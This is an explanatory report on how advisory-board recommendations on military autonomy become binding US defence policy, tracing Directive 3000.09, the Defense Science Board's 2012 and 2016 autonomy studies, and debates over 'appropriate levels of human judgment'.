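# How advisory recommendations on military autonomy become binding defence policy

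## Who gives advice on military autonomy, and what makes a defence rule binding

Defence ministries take outside advice on how far weapons should act on their own. In the United States, much of that advice has come from advisory boards of scientists, engineers, executives and retired officers, whom the Pentagon appoints to study a question and recommend an answer. A board may publish a detailed recommendation on when a machine may use lethal force, but the recommendation is not binding. A binding rule requires a separate document signed by an official with the authority to make rules, and that document may repeat, reword or omit the board's recommendation.

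### How an advisory board works

Congress set the rules for federal advisory bodies in the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which now stands in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023). The act covers almost any committee, board or commission that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice. Its central provision is that, unless a statute or the president directs otherwise, these bodies only advise, and the president or a federal officer alone decides what to do about their recommendations.

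Officials also control a board's meetings. A designated federal employee must call or approve each meeting, approve the agenda and attend, and can adjourn the session. Meetings are open to the public unless the president or the agency head gives written reasons for closing them. The board must keep detailed minutes, and anyone may inspect its papers, subject to the exemptions in freedom-of-information law. A board that an official has set up expires after two years unless an official renews it.

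The act requires a response only to public reports from committees that advise the president. Within a year of such a report, the president or a delegate must tell Congress what action they propose or why they will take none. This helps defence boards very little, because the secretary of defence has no such duty to respond to the boards that advise the secretary. Their reports can go unanswered, which is one reason why it is often so hard to find out what happened to a recommendation.

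Two boards recur in the American debate on autonomy. The older is the Defense Science Board, which dates from 1956. Under its *DSB Charter*, it gives independent advice on science, technology, manufacturing and Pentagon purchasing, and works on specific tasks from the department. The under secretary for research and engineering picks the topics and sets them out in terms of reference, according to the board's *Innovative Solutions for National Security*.

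Defense Secretary Ash Carter created the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 because he wanted advice from people who had run technology companies. Its first chair was Eric Schmidt, of Google's parent company. The board drafted the principles on artificial intelligence that the Pentagon adopted in 2020.

The department has since merged the two into a single board, the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. Its charter, dated 25 February 2026, sets out the procedure. The secretary, the deputy secretary or the under secretary for research and engineering gives the board a specific written task. A subcommittee may do the study, but it must take its findings to the full board of up to 40 members, not directly to the department. The members discuss the findings at a meeting, which must be open unless the law allows it to be closed, and then vote. A Federal Register notice for a 2024 meeting of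 the Defense Science Board listed votes on the classified findings of several studies, one of them on capabilities for future conflicts, so the public can know that a board voted without knowing what it voted for. The new board's report goes up through the under secretary, who "may act upon" it but is not required to by the charter.

The secretary or deputy secretary also appoints the members, renews their appointments each year and can change the membership to suit the current work. Lloyd Austin, President Biden's defence secretary, halted 42 boards at least temporarily, including the Defense Innovation Board, according to MeriTalk's *defense science board* page. *Defense Policy Board renewed* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that Pete Hegseth went further in a memo of 23 April 2025, dismissing the members of the department's advisory bodies to get "fresh thinking". The charters promise independent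 advice, and members may well give it, but the officials they advise can end their appointments.

### The ranks of American defence rules

An official who wants to act on a recommendation can choose among several kinds of text. They differ in who signs them and in how much trouble it takes to undo them. The rules for most of the Pentagon's own texts stand in the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), an instruction in force since 20 January 2026. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.)

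| Text | Who signs | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress passes it and the president normally signs | Until Congress amends or repeals it, unless it has an end date |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | Until a president replaces or rescinds it |
| Directive | The secretary or deputy secretary | No expiry date; the office in charge should update or cancel it within ten years |
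| Instruction | A senior official such as an under secretary, within that official's own field | As for a directive |
| Secretary's memorandum | The secretary or deputy secretary | No term in the issuance rules |
| Strategy | Varies | No term in the issuance rules |

A statute binds the secretary and everyone below, and it is the only text in the table that the executive branch cannot change on its own. Congress usually legislates on defence through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which it passes every year.

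A presidential memorandum binds the departments it addresses. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the secretary on 5 June 2026 to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The same memorandum rescinded an earlier president's memorandum on AI and national security in a single sentence, so a memorandum of this kind lasts only if the next president agrees with it.

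The directive is the rank that matters most for autonomy because the main American policy on it, Directive 3000.09, is one. It dates from 2012, and the current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved. The Pentagon reserves directives for matters that the secretary or deputy wants to oversee personally. Under the 2026 rules, most directives cannot exceed 12 pages or contain procedures. Directive 3000.09 is about twice that length and has a section on how officials review a weapon. Unless the office that administers the rules waives them, any rewrite will have to cut text. Text moved to a lower-ranking instruction would then need only an under secretary's signature.

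Lower-ranking officials can also make policy in their particular fields. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed guidance on AI-assisted software development that took effect in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

A secretary's memorandum is the quick way. It sets policy outside the normal process, so it can skip the rounds of comment and legal review that a directive must go through. It is also harder to see, since the Pentagon's public website does not give outsiders access to these memorandums unless officials clear them for release. Hegseth used one in 2026 to create a single manager for unmanned systems, according to Williams (2026), in *Under new management*. (A "directive-type memorandum" is something else, a stopgap inside the normal process that lapses after two years unless officials extend it.)

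A Pentagon strategy states aims and is not a formal issuance. But a lower-ranking document can become binding if a directive requires consistency with it. The AI ethical principles (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable) began as a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense dated 21 February 2020. Directive 3000.09 now requires the AI in a weapon to be consistent with those principles and with a strategy document on responsible AI.

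Once a draft exists, the standard timetable for issuing or reissuing a directive is 160 working days, or 192 with an optional extra legal review. Other offices comment and may formally object, lawyers check that the text is legally sufficient, and then it goes for signature. The drafting office may proceed despite an objection if it sets out both sides of the dispute for whoever signs. The president or the secretary can demand a faster timetable. The 90 days in the 2026 memorandum contain only about 62 working days, so officials could not have met that deadline on the standard timetable.

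Cancelling a directive takes 51 working days on the standard timetable. If no office objects, the chief of staff of the office in charge may approve the cancellation, even though the secretary or deputy signed the directive. Someone of at least the original signer's rank has to approve it only if an office objects.

A Pentagon directive cannot override a statute or stop the next secretary from changing it. It also cannot impose duties on the public or on other agencies, because the Pentagon must put rules of that kind in the Code of Federal Regulations. Nor does it give outsiders a right to sue. Directive 3000.09 assigns duties to the department's own offices, so a campaign group that thought the Pentagon had broken it would have little basis for a lawsuit. Presidents tend to state this limit in their own orders, and the White House memorandum of June 2026 ends with a clause disclaiming any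 right "enforceable at law or in equity".

### Autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and human judgment

Under the Department of Defense directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further operator input. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen uses the decades-old Israeli Harpy drone to show that a weapon can be autonomous without machine learning. In its autonomous mode, the Harpy circles over an area for up to nine hours and compares the radio emissions it picks up with a stored library of enemy radars. When it finds a match, it homes in and attacks without a person having chosen that particular radar.

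A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The standard example, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also uses, is the "fire and forget" missile. A pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile steers itself the rest of the way. A semi-autonomous weapon may also find and track possible targets, rank those the operator has selected and time the shot, as long as a person decides what to hit.

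The operator may also select a group, such as one particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Noah Tan raises an awkward case in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive the tanks have scattered. May the drones hunt for them one by one? Tan thinks this would arguably break the link to the original human choice, and the directive does not settle it. (Tan treats the ban on broad classes as something a reader might infer from the directive's examples. In fact its glossary is explicit.)

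The same machine can be an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon, depending partly on how people decide to use it. Tan's example is the American company Anduril's Altius drone, which by some measures could carry out a whole attack alone. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision to engage, and when used this way the drone is semi-autonomous.

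The directive sets one overarching standard for both classes: developers must design the weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define the phrase. A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. A commander may exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually or approving each shot.

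The directive does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves every engagement. Senior soldiers have believed that it does. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for counter-drone weapons, said that policy required a human "within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement. Allen writes that Pelini "is simply wrong" and that some of the defensive systems in question did not even need special approval. Such a misreading can make practice stricter than the rule, but that protection lasts only until someone reads the text.

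There is a good reason for the loose wording. A ship under attack from dozens of missiles leaves its crew no time to approve each interception, and one fixed level of control would either cripple that defence or be far too lax for a drone hunting people in a town. But outsiders cannot easily tell when the Pentagon has broken the standard, and in practice the officials who approve a weapon decide what the standard means. "Meaningful human control", the phrase that several European advisers and many campaigners prefer, is meant to be stricter, though Tan finds it just as ambiguous.

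### Four questions to ask of a rule

How firmly a text binds depends not only on its rank but also on whom it binds, who can waive it, who checks compliance, and what follows a breach. Directive 3000.09 is a good first test because these points are less obvious than one might expect from the word "policy".

It binds every part of the Defense Department, from the secretary's office to the combatant commands, in designing, buying, testing and using these weapons. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed platforms. It affects companies only indirectly, through what the Pentagon will buy.

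A waiver is an authorised official's decision that a requirement need not apply in a given case. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need". This review is the approval that top officials must give to certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The waiver clause covers only the review, so the duty to design for human judgment stays in force, but senior officials skip the step at which they would verify that the weapon meets it.

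The department does almost all of the checking itself. Testers, lawyers and under secretaries take part, and a working group supports the reviewers. Every member of the group must be a government employee or a serving member of the forces. The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to committees of government officers and employees, so the group does not have to open its meetings or minutes to the public, though its work affects weapons more directly than any advisory board's does. Congress can see some of the process from outside, because recent defence acts require the Pentagon to notify it of changes to the directive and of waivers.

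The department may not develop or field a weapon if the reviewers refuse approval, but the directive contains no offences or penalties for a breach. A service member who disobeys a lawful order can face a court-martial, and an official can lose a job or a promotion, but those consequences come from military law and from superiors. If the superiors overlook a breach, the directive gives nobody else the means to punish it. People inside the department must follow the directive unless someone with authority waives or changes it, so it is binding in a weaker sense than most readers would expect.

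### Four outcomes, and the difficulty of proving influence

Suppose a board recommends that every autonomous weapon have a switch that lets an operator stop it. The recommendation counts as adopted if the secretary signs a directive with that requirement, and as modified if the directive requires a switch only "where practicable". It counts as diverted if the department writes no rule but pays for research on remote shut-off or opens an office to work on it. If the department does none of these things, the recommendation counts as ignored. Boards usually make several recommendations, so one report can have more than one of these outcomes.

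Diverted is not necessarily a worse result than adopted, because a well-funded programme may change what soldiers carry more than a clause would. But the programme lasts only as long as its funding and creates no rule that anyone could breach. The label "ignored" also needs caution, because a recommendation may have gone into a classified text or a secretary's memorandum that the public cannot read.

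It is much easier to show that a rule matches a piece of advice than that the advice caused the rule. Similar wording is poor evidence of causation, because both texts may draw on a third. The 2012 directive already used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The first of the 2020 AI principles, which began as a board's proposal, calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and the 2023 directive reproduces that principle. Someone who compared only the 2020 and 2023 texts could credit the board with a phrase that the Pentagon had already been using for eight years.

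Close dates between advice and policy are similarly weak evidence that one led to the other. The 2023 directive appeared ten years and two months after the first, about when the department's ten-year rule would have called for a new version regardless of any advice. Some of the update was administrative. Allen notes in the CSIS commentary that one of the officials named as reviewers in the old text held a post that no longer existed. He also observes that the Pentagon and the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress chartered, both saw no need for a broad rewrite. The commission may have persuaded the Pentagon, but the Pentagon could just as well have reached the same view alone.

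Officials can also influence the advice they receive, because they choose a board's members and set its tasks. An under secretary who has already decided on a rule can ask a board to study the question, then cite its report to support the rule.

The records that could show whether a board's advice shaped a rule are mostly unavailable to the public. A board's own papers are largely open, but Pentagon offices comment on draft directives using standard forms in an internal system, where the drafting office sorts the comments. Outsiders see the advice and the finished rule and have to guess what happened in between. Better evidence of influence is a signed text that credits the board, an account from someone who took part in the drafting, or an unusual phrase or number that appears in the advice and nowhere earlier.

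## The Defense Science Board's 2012 report and the first directive on autonomous weapons

In July 2012 the Defense Science Board sent the Pentagon a report on autonomy, and on 21 November the Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons. Comparing the two texts suggests only a weak link between the advice and the rule. They came from different offices, which were working on different problems. The Federation of American Scientists mentioned the board's report when it announced the directive, but did not say that one had led to the other.

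### What the board found

The study began in March 2010 with terms of reference in a memorandum from the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, the official in charge of buying weapons. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reprints the memorandum, which called for the quickest and most efficient route to the "battlefield potential of autonomous systems". The board was to look for missed opportunities and self-imposed limits, such as habits carried over from crewed vehicles, but the memorandum did not cover when a machine may use lethal force.

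Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and James Shields of the Draper Laboratory led a task force of twelve. It included academics, retired senior officers and people from Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems.

The Defense Science Board task force's main conclusion was that the armed forces used too little autonomy. Automatic take-off and landing, route-following and automatic return to base after a lost radio link all worked, but the services used them inconsistently. The task force blamed poor design, uncoordinated research and the rush to get unmanned systems to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. It also blamed a misconception, common in the press and among some military leaders, that autonomy means computers make independent decisions and nobody controls them.

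The board stated that "all autonomous systems are supervised by human operators at some level". It argued that software acts only within limits that people have designed, and that no machine is fully autonomous, any more than a soldier is. That is true, but supervision in this broad sense applies to almost any machine under a commander, whether or not a person can stop a particular missile after launch. The statement is therefore little help in writing a rule about weapons.

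The board's most distinctive recommendation was to abandon "levels of autonomy", the scales from full human control to full machine control that the services had spent a good deal of time and money defining. The board traced most of these scales to work that Thomas Sheridan did for NASA, which described how a person and a machine share tasks at a given moment. Planners had treated those descriptions as stages of development and assigned each vehicle a single level. But a drone may follow its route unaided while one person operates its camera and another decides whether to fire. It is then at several levels at once, and the mix changes during a flight.

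The board offered a framework for making design choices explicit in place of levels of autonomy. Designers would ask which tasks should go to the computer at each rank, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander, and how that division changes over the course of a mission. They would also set out the trade-offs. For example, a system tuned for expected conditions tends to be brittle in others.

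The board found that no autonomous unmanned system had formally completed operational testing before it reached the field, because urgent wartime needs came first. The usual tests would also have been a poor fit, because test agencies were used to checking every requirement along every path through the software, and an autonomous system reacts to changing surroundings in ways that testers cannot list in advance. The board asked the under secretary for acquisition to set up research on new test methods, on measuring operators' trust, and on interfaces that show users why a system decided as it did. It counted lack of trust among the main barriers to wider use, but acknowledged that the distrust had some basis, since systems with more autonomy had brought new kinds of failure, some of which had ended in friendly-fire deaths.

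### What the directive required

Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter signed as deputy secretary, deals only with weapons. It classifies them by whether a human or the weapon selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. Its definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons have barely changed since. The glossary also defines a "human-supervised" autonomous weapon, which lets operators stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

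The first directive's central standard for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons was "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the 2023 rewrite kept the wording. The directive also sets requirements that are easier to check. A weapon must finish an engagement within a time consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, or break off or request more human input. Trained operators must find its controls easy to understand and must be able to see its status. If an unmanned vehicle with a semi-autonomous weapon loses its radio link, the weapon must not start choosing targets that no authorised person has selected.

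The testing rules call for realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and for analysis of unexpected behaviour that emerges in complex surroundings. Whenever the system changes after the first round of operational testing, testers must run a regression test, which checks whether new software has broken something that used to work. They must also identify any new "operating state" and test how the whole system behaves in it.

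The approval rule is the part that did most to change procedure. Three kinds of use go through the normal process for buying weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not
- human-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they do not select people as targets
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment

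Any other use needs the approval of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. A supervised gun that shoots down rockets aimed at a base goes through the normal approval process, but the same gun set to select people as targets would need all three officials' approval at both stages. They must be satisfied with the provisions for human judgment, safeguards against failure and tampering, testing and legal compliance. In cases of "urgent military operational need" they may ask the deputy secretary to waive any of these requirements except the legal review.

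The 2012 directive, like the present version, bound the whole Defense Department, left the department's own staff to check compliance, and set no penalties. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) pointed out that the directive did not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which was carrying out its own drone strikes. The directive also did not require the Pentagon to tell Congress about approvals or waivers.

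### Who drafted it, and what for

The directive came from the office of the under secretary for policy. Paul Scharre, who worked there and later joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, led the working group that wrote it. Army AL&T's *Robotics revolutionary* and the introduction to Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, both credit him with that role. The CNAS introduction dates the drafting to 2012 but doesn't give the month it began.

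The directive's stated purpose was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning harm to people or objects that the operators did not intend to attack. The glossary lists coding errors, jamming, decoys, hacking and human error among the possible causes. Scharre described a second, more bureaucratic aim in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019), saying that the directive laid out how the department should "think through this kind of challenge" and review weapons in future. No country had published a policy on such weapons before, so an American programme manager proposing such a weapon had no public rule to consult.

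The first directive's review process was hard to use. Scharre told Freedburg (2023), in *DoD’s Clarified AI Policy Flashes ‘Green Light’ for Robotic Weapons*, that the directive required a review without explaining how to start one or whom to approach. He added that nothing in the purchasing system required anyone to ask whether a weapon needed the review. If nobody raised the question, a weapon could have missed the review without any official having to sign a waiver.

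### The two texts compared

| Point | Board's report, July 2012 | Directive, November 2012 | Outcome of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Make more use of autonomy | Reduce failures that cause unintended engagements | Diverted |
| Definition of autonomy | A capability of people and machine together, with a framework instead of fixed levels | A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself once activated | Diverted |
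| Human role | Divide tasks explicitly and show users why the system acts as it does | Design for appropriate human judgment and show operators the system's status | Modified |
| Testing | Research into new methods, including ways to measure trust | Realistic tests, new tests after changes, and an official to oversee new methods | Modified |

The first two recommendations had no visible effect on the directive, which neither encourages wider use nor mentions the board's framework. They did reach the research programmes. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing by the head of the Pentagon's research group on autonomy, begins with the board's report, its definition of autonomy and its three-part framework. The briefing's research areas cover machine perception, human–machine interaction, teaming and testing, all of which the board had wanted emphasised. This is good evidence that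 the board influenced research planning, although a plan of this kind is not binding.

"Modified" overstates how much of the board's position on the human role the directive kept. The board wanted users to see the basis of a machine's decisions, but the directive requires only feedback on the system's status. The board also held that people supervise every autonomous system at some level, whereas the directive treats supervision as a feature of only some autonomous weapons.

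The two documents match most closely on testing. The board wanted the under secretary for acquisition to create new test techniques, and the directive gave that official oversight of research priorities, "including the development of new methods" of testing. The directive did not set up a programme or provide money, and it left out the measurement of trust. It also relied on regression testing, which the board thought test agencies used too heavily for this kind of software. The directive uses it more narrowly, to check that changes have not damaged safety features, so the two positions are compatible. Still, a drafter working from the board's report would probably have mentioned the method's limits.

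The report may have led to the directive, but the dates do not favour that explanation. The board's chairman forwarded the final report on 19 July, about 86 working days before Carter signed the directive. The Pentagon now allows 160 working days for a directive. The timetable in 2012 may have been different, but the drafters had probably started before the final report arrived. They could have learned its contents earlier, because *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012) set out the same recommendations in slides dated June. The report did not become public until about September, when FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* reported its release.

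Closeness in time does not by itself show that a report influenced the directive. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a call to ban fully autonomous weapons, only two days before the directive, which was too little time to draft, circulate and sign a Pentagon directive in response.

The offices involved suggest that two parts of the Pentagon responded to the same technology largely separately. The board reported to the acquisition side of the department, while the policy side wrote the directive. The task force's list of briefers includes officers, laboratory scientists and six defence contractors, but nobody from the policy office. The board's main recommendations do not include a directive on weapons or senior approval of lethal ones, which was central to what Scharre's group produced. The under secretary for acquisition received the report and was also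 one of the three approving officials, so some of the board's thinking on testing may have reached the directive through that office.

### Why the text says "human judgment"

The directive does not contain the words "human in the loop". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that the omission was intentional. He worked in the office that produced the 2023 version, so his account of 2012 is not first-hand, but the original text supports it. The directive let supervised defensive weapons that select and engage targets go through the normal approval route. One is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. An operator usually controls it directly, but can switch it to automatic when more missiles arrive than a person can track. A rule that a person must approve every engagement would have forbidden this automatic mode, which the Navy had relied on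 for three decades.

Horowitz says people exercise judgment over the Phalanx when a commander authorises its use and when an operator switches it to automatic. He applies the same reasoning to a future missile that searches for its own target after launch and cannot be recalled. A commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has fired, as with today's radar-guided missiles. The missile is a harder case than he allows, because the Phalanx stays beside its crew and defends a small area. With the missile, people exercise all their judgment before launch, and the quality of that judgment depends on how well they can predict what the missile will find.

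Horowitz gives a similar reason for the government's opposition to "meaningful human control". He thinks the phrase implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive, let alone unguided ones. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) still urges the department to adopt meaningful human control as a standard.

Critics objected almost immediately that "appropriate" was vague. Duck of Minerva's *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2012) said the term "leaves a lot open to interpretation", especially while people were still arguing about whether humans are the better judges of when to shoot. Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator watching a dozen weapons, each able to fire unless stopped, would meet the standard. The group conceded that a concrete definition was difficult at that stage, but thought the department would need one if it wanted more autonomy.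 Deveraux (2026), who sees military benefits in these weapons, also asks the department to define appropriate human judgment at every stage of an engagement, in a monograph on a Defense Department website.

Defenders of the directive can reply, as the government argued in 2018, that the right level of human judgment varies, so the senior review must determine it case by case. Scharre acknowledged to C4ISRNET that the directive "doesn't answer" the overarching question of what the department's policy on autonomy and human control is.

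The reply is weak because the reviewers had not worked it out either. For *Army of None* (2018), his book on autonomous weapons, Scharre interviewed Frank Kendall, the under secretary for acquisition and one of the three approving officials. Kendall wondered whether it would be better to let the machine act when a person had no time to. When asked for an answer, he said, "I don't think we've decided that yet." Robert Work, who as deputy secretary could grant waivers, was more at ease. He saw no problem with firing a missile at a Russian battalion from 150 nautical miles away and letting the missile choose among the tanks and guns it found. He also said that there would always be "a man or woman in the loop", meaning someone who launches the weapon and sets the type of target.

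The critics have the stronger case, though not by as much as they think. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is too vague to settle a disputed case, and the drafters could have defined it without requiring a person to approve every shot. They could have listed what reviewers must weigh, such as how many weapons one person oversees or how long a weapon may search for targets. But the directive's other rules do settle some cases. For example, a supervised gun that selects people as targets needs senior approval regardless of what "appropriate" means.

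### The moratorium that never was

Some early readers mistook the directive for a temporary ban. Human Rights Watch called it "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, lasting up to ten years and subject to waivers. The group also wrongly thought that the directive recognised a basic requirement for a human in the loop when forces use lethal weapons.

The directive exempts three kinds of use from senior review. It does not forbid other uses, but sets out who must approve them and what those officials must check. Human Rights Watch's first mistake was to read the three exempt uses as the only ones the Pentagon allowed, and so to treat the three officials' approval as a waiver of a ban. An official who approves a lethal autonomous weapon under this procedure is following the rule, not setting it aside as a waiver would. Officials could have imposed something like a moratorium by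 refusing every application, but the directive did not instruct them to.

The directive's ten-year limit came from an administrative clause that cited the Pentagon's general rules for directives and was not specific to weapons. The department had to reissue, cancel or confirm the directive within five years, or it would expire on 21 November 2022. If the directive had lapsed, the special review would have ended too, and lethal autonomous weapons would have faced fewer requirements than before.

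Within a week of the directive's signing, Mark Gubrud wrote for a campaign group that it looked at first glance like "a stony rejection" of calls for a ban (*DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2012). The next year, in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the SASS Institute republished as *US killer robot policy* (2013), he rejected both the view that the directive was a moratorium and the belief that a human would always decide. The Defense Science Board's next study of autonomy agreed that the directive was not a ban, according to C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016).

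The misreading persisted inside the Pentagon. Horowitz recalls that many people there believed the directive prohibited autonomous weapons, and he thinks this belief held back development. If he is right, the directive restrained the department more than intended. In May 2017 the Department of Defense reissued the directive without its expiry date, describing the changes as administrative.

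## The Defense Science Board's 2016 study, which led to programmes and not to rules

Eleven months before that reissue, the Defense Science Board (2016) published its *Summer Study on Autonomy*. It was much larger than the 2012 report and made 26 recommendations, ten of them for projects with a stated price. Nothing from the study entered Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon later spent money in some of the areas the board had identified, though that spending is only loosely linked to the study.

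### What Kendall asked for

Frank Kendall, the under secretary for acquisition, commissioned the study on 17 November 2014, just after the department had announced a wider search for next-generation weapons, according to Inside Defense. In his memo, quoted in *The Military's New Year's Resolution for Artificial Intelligence* (Tucker, 2014), Kendall asked the board to identify the "science, engineering, and policy problems" that stood in the way of wider use of autonomy. One of his questions was "When is human intervention required?" The 2010 terms of reference had not raised the use of lethal force, but the 2014 terms at least left room for advice on it.

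Ruth David and Paul Nielsen, a retired Air Force general, led a group of nearly 60 people. Its members came from defence companies and government laboratories, as well as Amazon, Google and IBM, and included both leaders of the 2012 task force. The group heard monthly briefings from February to July 2015. Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the directive, spoke at the first session, so the members could ask him about it. Kendall and Robert Work, the deputy secretary, spoke at the second.

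The group then met for two weeks in August in Irvine, California. The Department of Defense's *Defense Science Board; Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* (2015) closed every session to the public, citing the legal exemptions for classified and confidential commercial information. The report came out ten months after the meeting.

### Twenty-six recommendations

| Group | Number | Main addressees | Estimated cost |
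|---|---|---|---|
| Department-wide changes | 11 | Deputy secretary, under secretaries, test offices, service chiefs | None given |
| Demonstration projects | 10 | Offices in the armed services, the research agency DARPA, intelligence agencies, Cyber Command | About $1.2 billion in all, over two to five years |
| "Stretch problems", mostly prize competitions | 5 | DARPA (three), an Army purchasing office, an Air Force laboratory | Varies, for example $75 million over four years |

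Nearly half of the $1.2 billion was for software that shares out radio frequencies among friendly forces and jams the enemy's. The other projects ranged from cyber defence to a robotic warehouse that the Army could move.

The board attached no prices to the first eleven recommendations, but David and Nielsen wrote that acting on them was "of far greater importance" and urgency than any single programme. They argued that the Pentagon was poor at specifying, buying and testing software, so a successful prototype would stall before reaching the troops unless those practices changed. The projects were meant partly to test the new practices. The board wanted an executive committee of senior officials to push autonomous systems through, as a similar committee had done for stealth aircraft. It also wanted career tracks for specialists, staff exchanges with industry, and a permanent team to work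 out how to defeat an enemy's autonomous systems.

The under secretary for policy, whose office oversees Directive 3000.09, appears in only one of the 26 recommendations. In it, the board asked three senior officials to "anticipate cultural objections" by having every autonomous programme write a communications plan and talk to the public. The board suggested learning from the Army's experience of explaining how it destroys chemical weapons. It had called a shift in the "policy, legal, and cultural framework" one of the most important steps towards faster adoption, but its recommendation dealt only with public opinion.

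The board understood that the directive permits lethal autonomous weapons after a stricter review, which is probably why it did not ask for an amendment. Tucker, by contrast, had written that the directive "expressly prohibits" unmanned systems from attacking targets that no operator has selected, quoting a clause that applies only when a system loses its communications. If the board had shared Tucker's reading, it would have had to recommend changing the directive before it could recommend some of its own projects.

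### Too much trust and too little

The board thought that the armed forces would not adopt autonomy widely unless people trusted it. It wanted that trust to match what a machine could do. It warned that over-trust and under-trust both lead to misuse, and that either can arise while engineers are still designing the system.

Some of the causes clearly lead to too much trust or too little, though the report does not sort them this way. An operator is likely to trust a machine too much if the machine cannot detect, or does not show, that it has left the conditions it was built for. Software that learns makes this problem worse because it may no longer behave as it did in training. An operator is more likely to trust a machine too little when its sensors and reasoning differ from a person's and it cannot explain its decisions, so that even sound ones look arbitrary. People and machines can also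 work towards different goals without anyone noticing. In several airliner accidents of the 1990s, the crew tried to stay on the approach path while the flight computer acted to abort the landing.

The board asked designers to let people see a system's state, predict its next move, and correct or stop it in time. It also wanted each machine to keep a permanent record of the reasoning behind its actions, and a team playing the enemy to attack the design at every stage.

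The board doubted that a person could serve as an emergency backup. It said it was well documented that people busy with another task cannot suddenly take over and diagnose a complex fault. Although the board did not make the connection, this casts doubt on one reason the directive lets some defensive weapons skip senior review, which is that an operator supervises them and can step in.

The study proposed that people and machines train by rehearsing missions together. A machine could come with a history of its training and experience, much as a soldier has a service record and a rank.

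Testing was the hardest part, because nobody can test learning software exhaustively. Its behaviour changes with experience, and there may be no single correct answer to check it against. The board proposed running thousands of simulated cases, comparing the simulation with live trials at the extremes of the system's performance, and continuing to test after the system reaches the troops. This approach conflicts with the Pentagon's strict separation of tests during development from tests before fielding. The board suggested trying the new methods on supply planning first, since an experienced logistician can quickly tell whether a plan is good.

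### A minefield that moves

The most instructive of the ten projects about rules is a minefield of armed undersea drones. The board asked the Navy and DARPA to spend about $60 million over three years on an experiment. An unmanned submarine, possibly close to 100 feet long, would leave a port or a ship, travel alone to a distant strait or harbour mouth, and release small torpedo-like vehicles. The vehicles would wait or search, compare the sounds and radio signals of passing ships with a stored library, and attack those that matched. Ideally they would also spread out to close any gap left by a lost vehicle.

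The experiment had three phases:

1. Unmanned surface boats would show that they could detect warships, home in on them and hold a narrow passage together.
2. If that worked, a field of the underwater weapons would do the same, and the Navy would test whether it could command them there.
3. The large submarine would deliver the field by itself, and the weapons would "detonate" dummy charges near a target ship.

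The board acknowledged engineering problems. Commercial undersea drones are generally too slow to catch a ship, so they might have to lie in wait like ordinary mines. They also might not carry enough explosive to sink a ship. The two existing Navy mines that the board used for comparison hold 200 and 1,350 pounds. A purpose-built torpedo would do better, but might not be ready in time.

Humans would control the weapons largely through one message, telling the weapons or the large submarine carrying them to become active. They might hide it in sounds that resembled local shipping or sea animals. The weapons would then choose their own targets, though the submarine might relay some limited commands.

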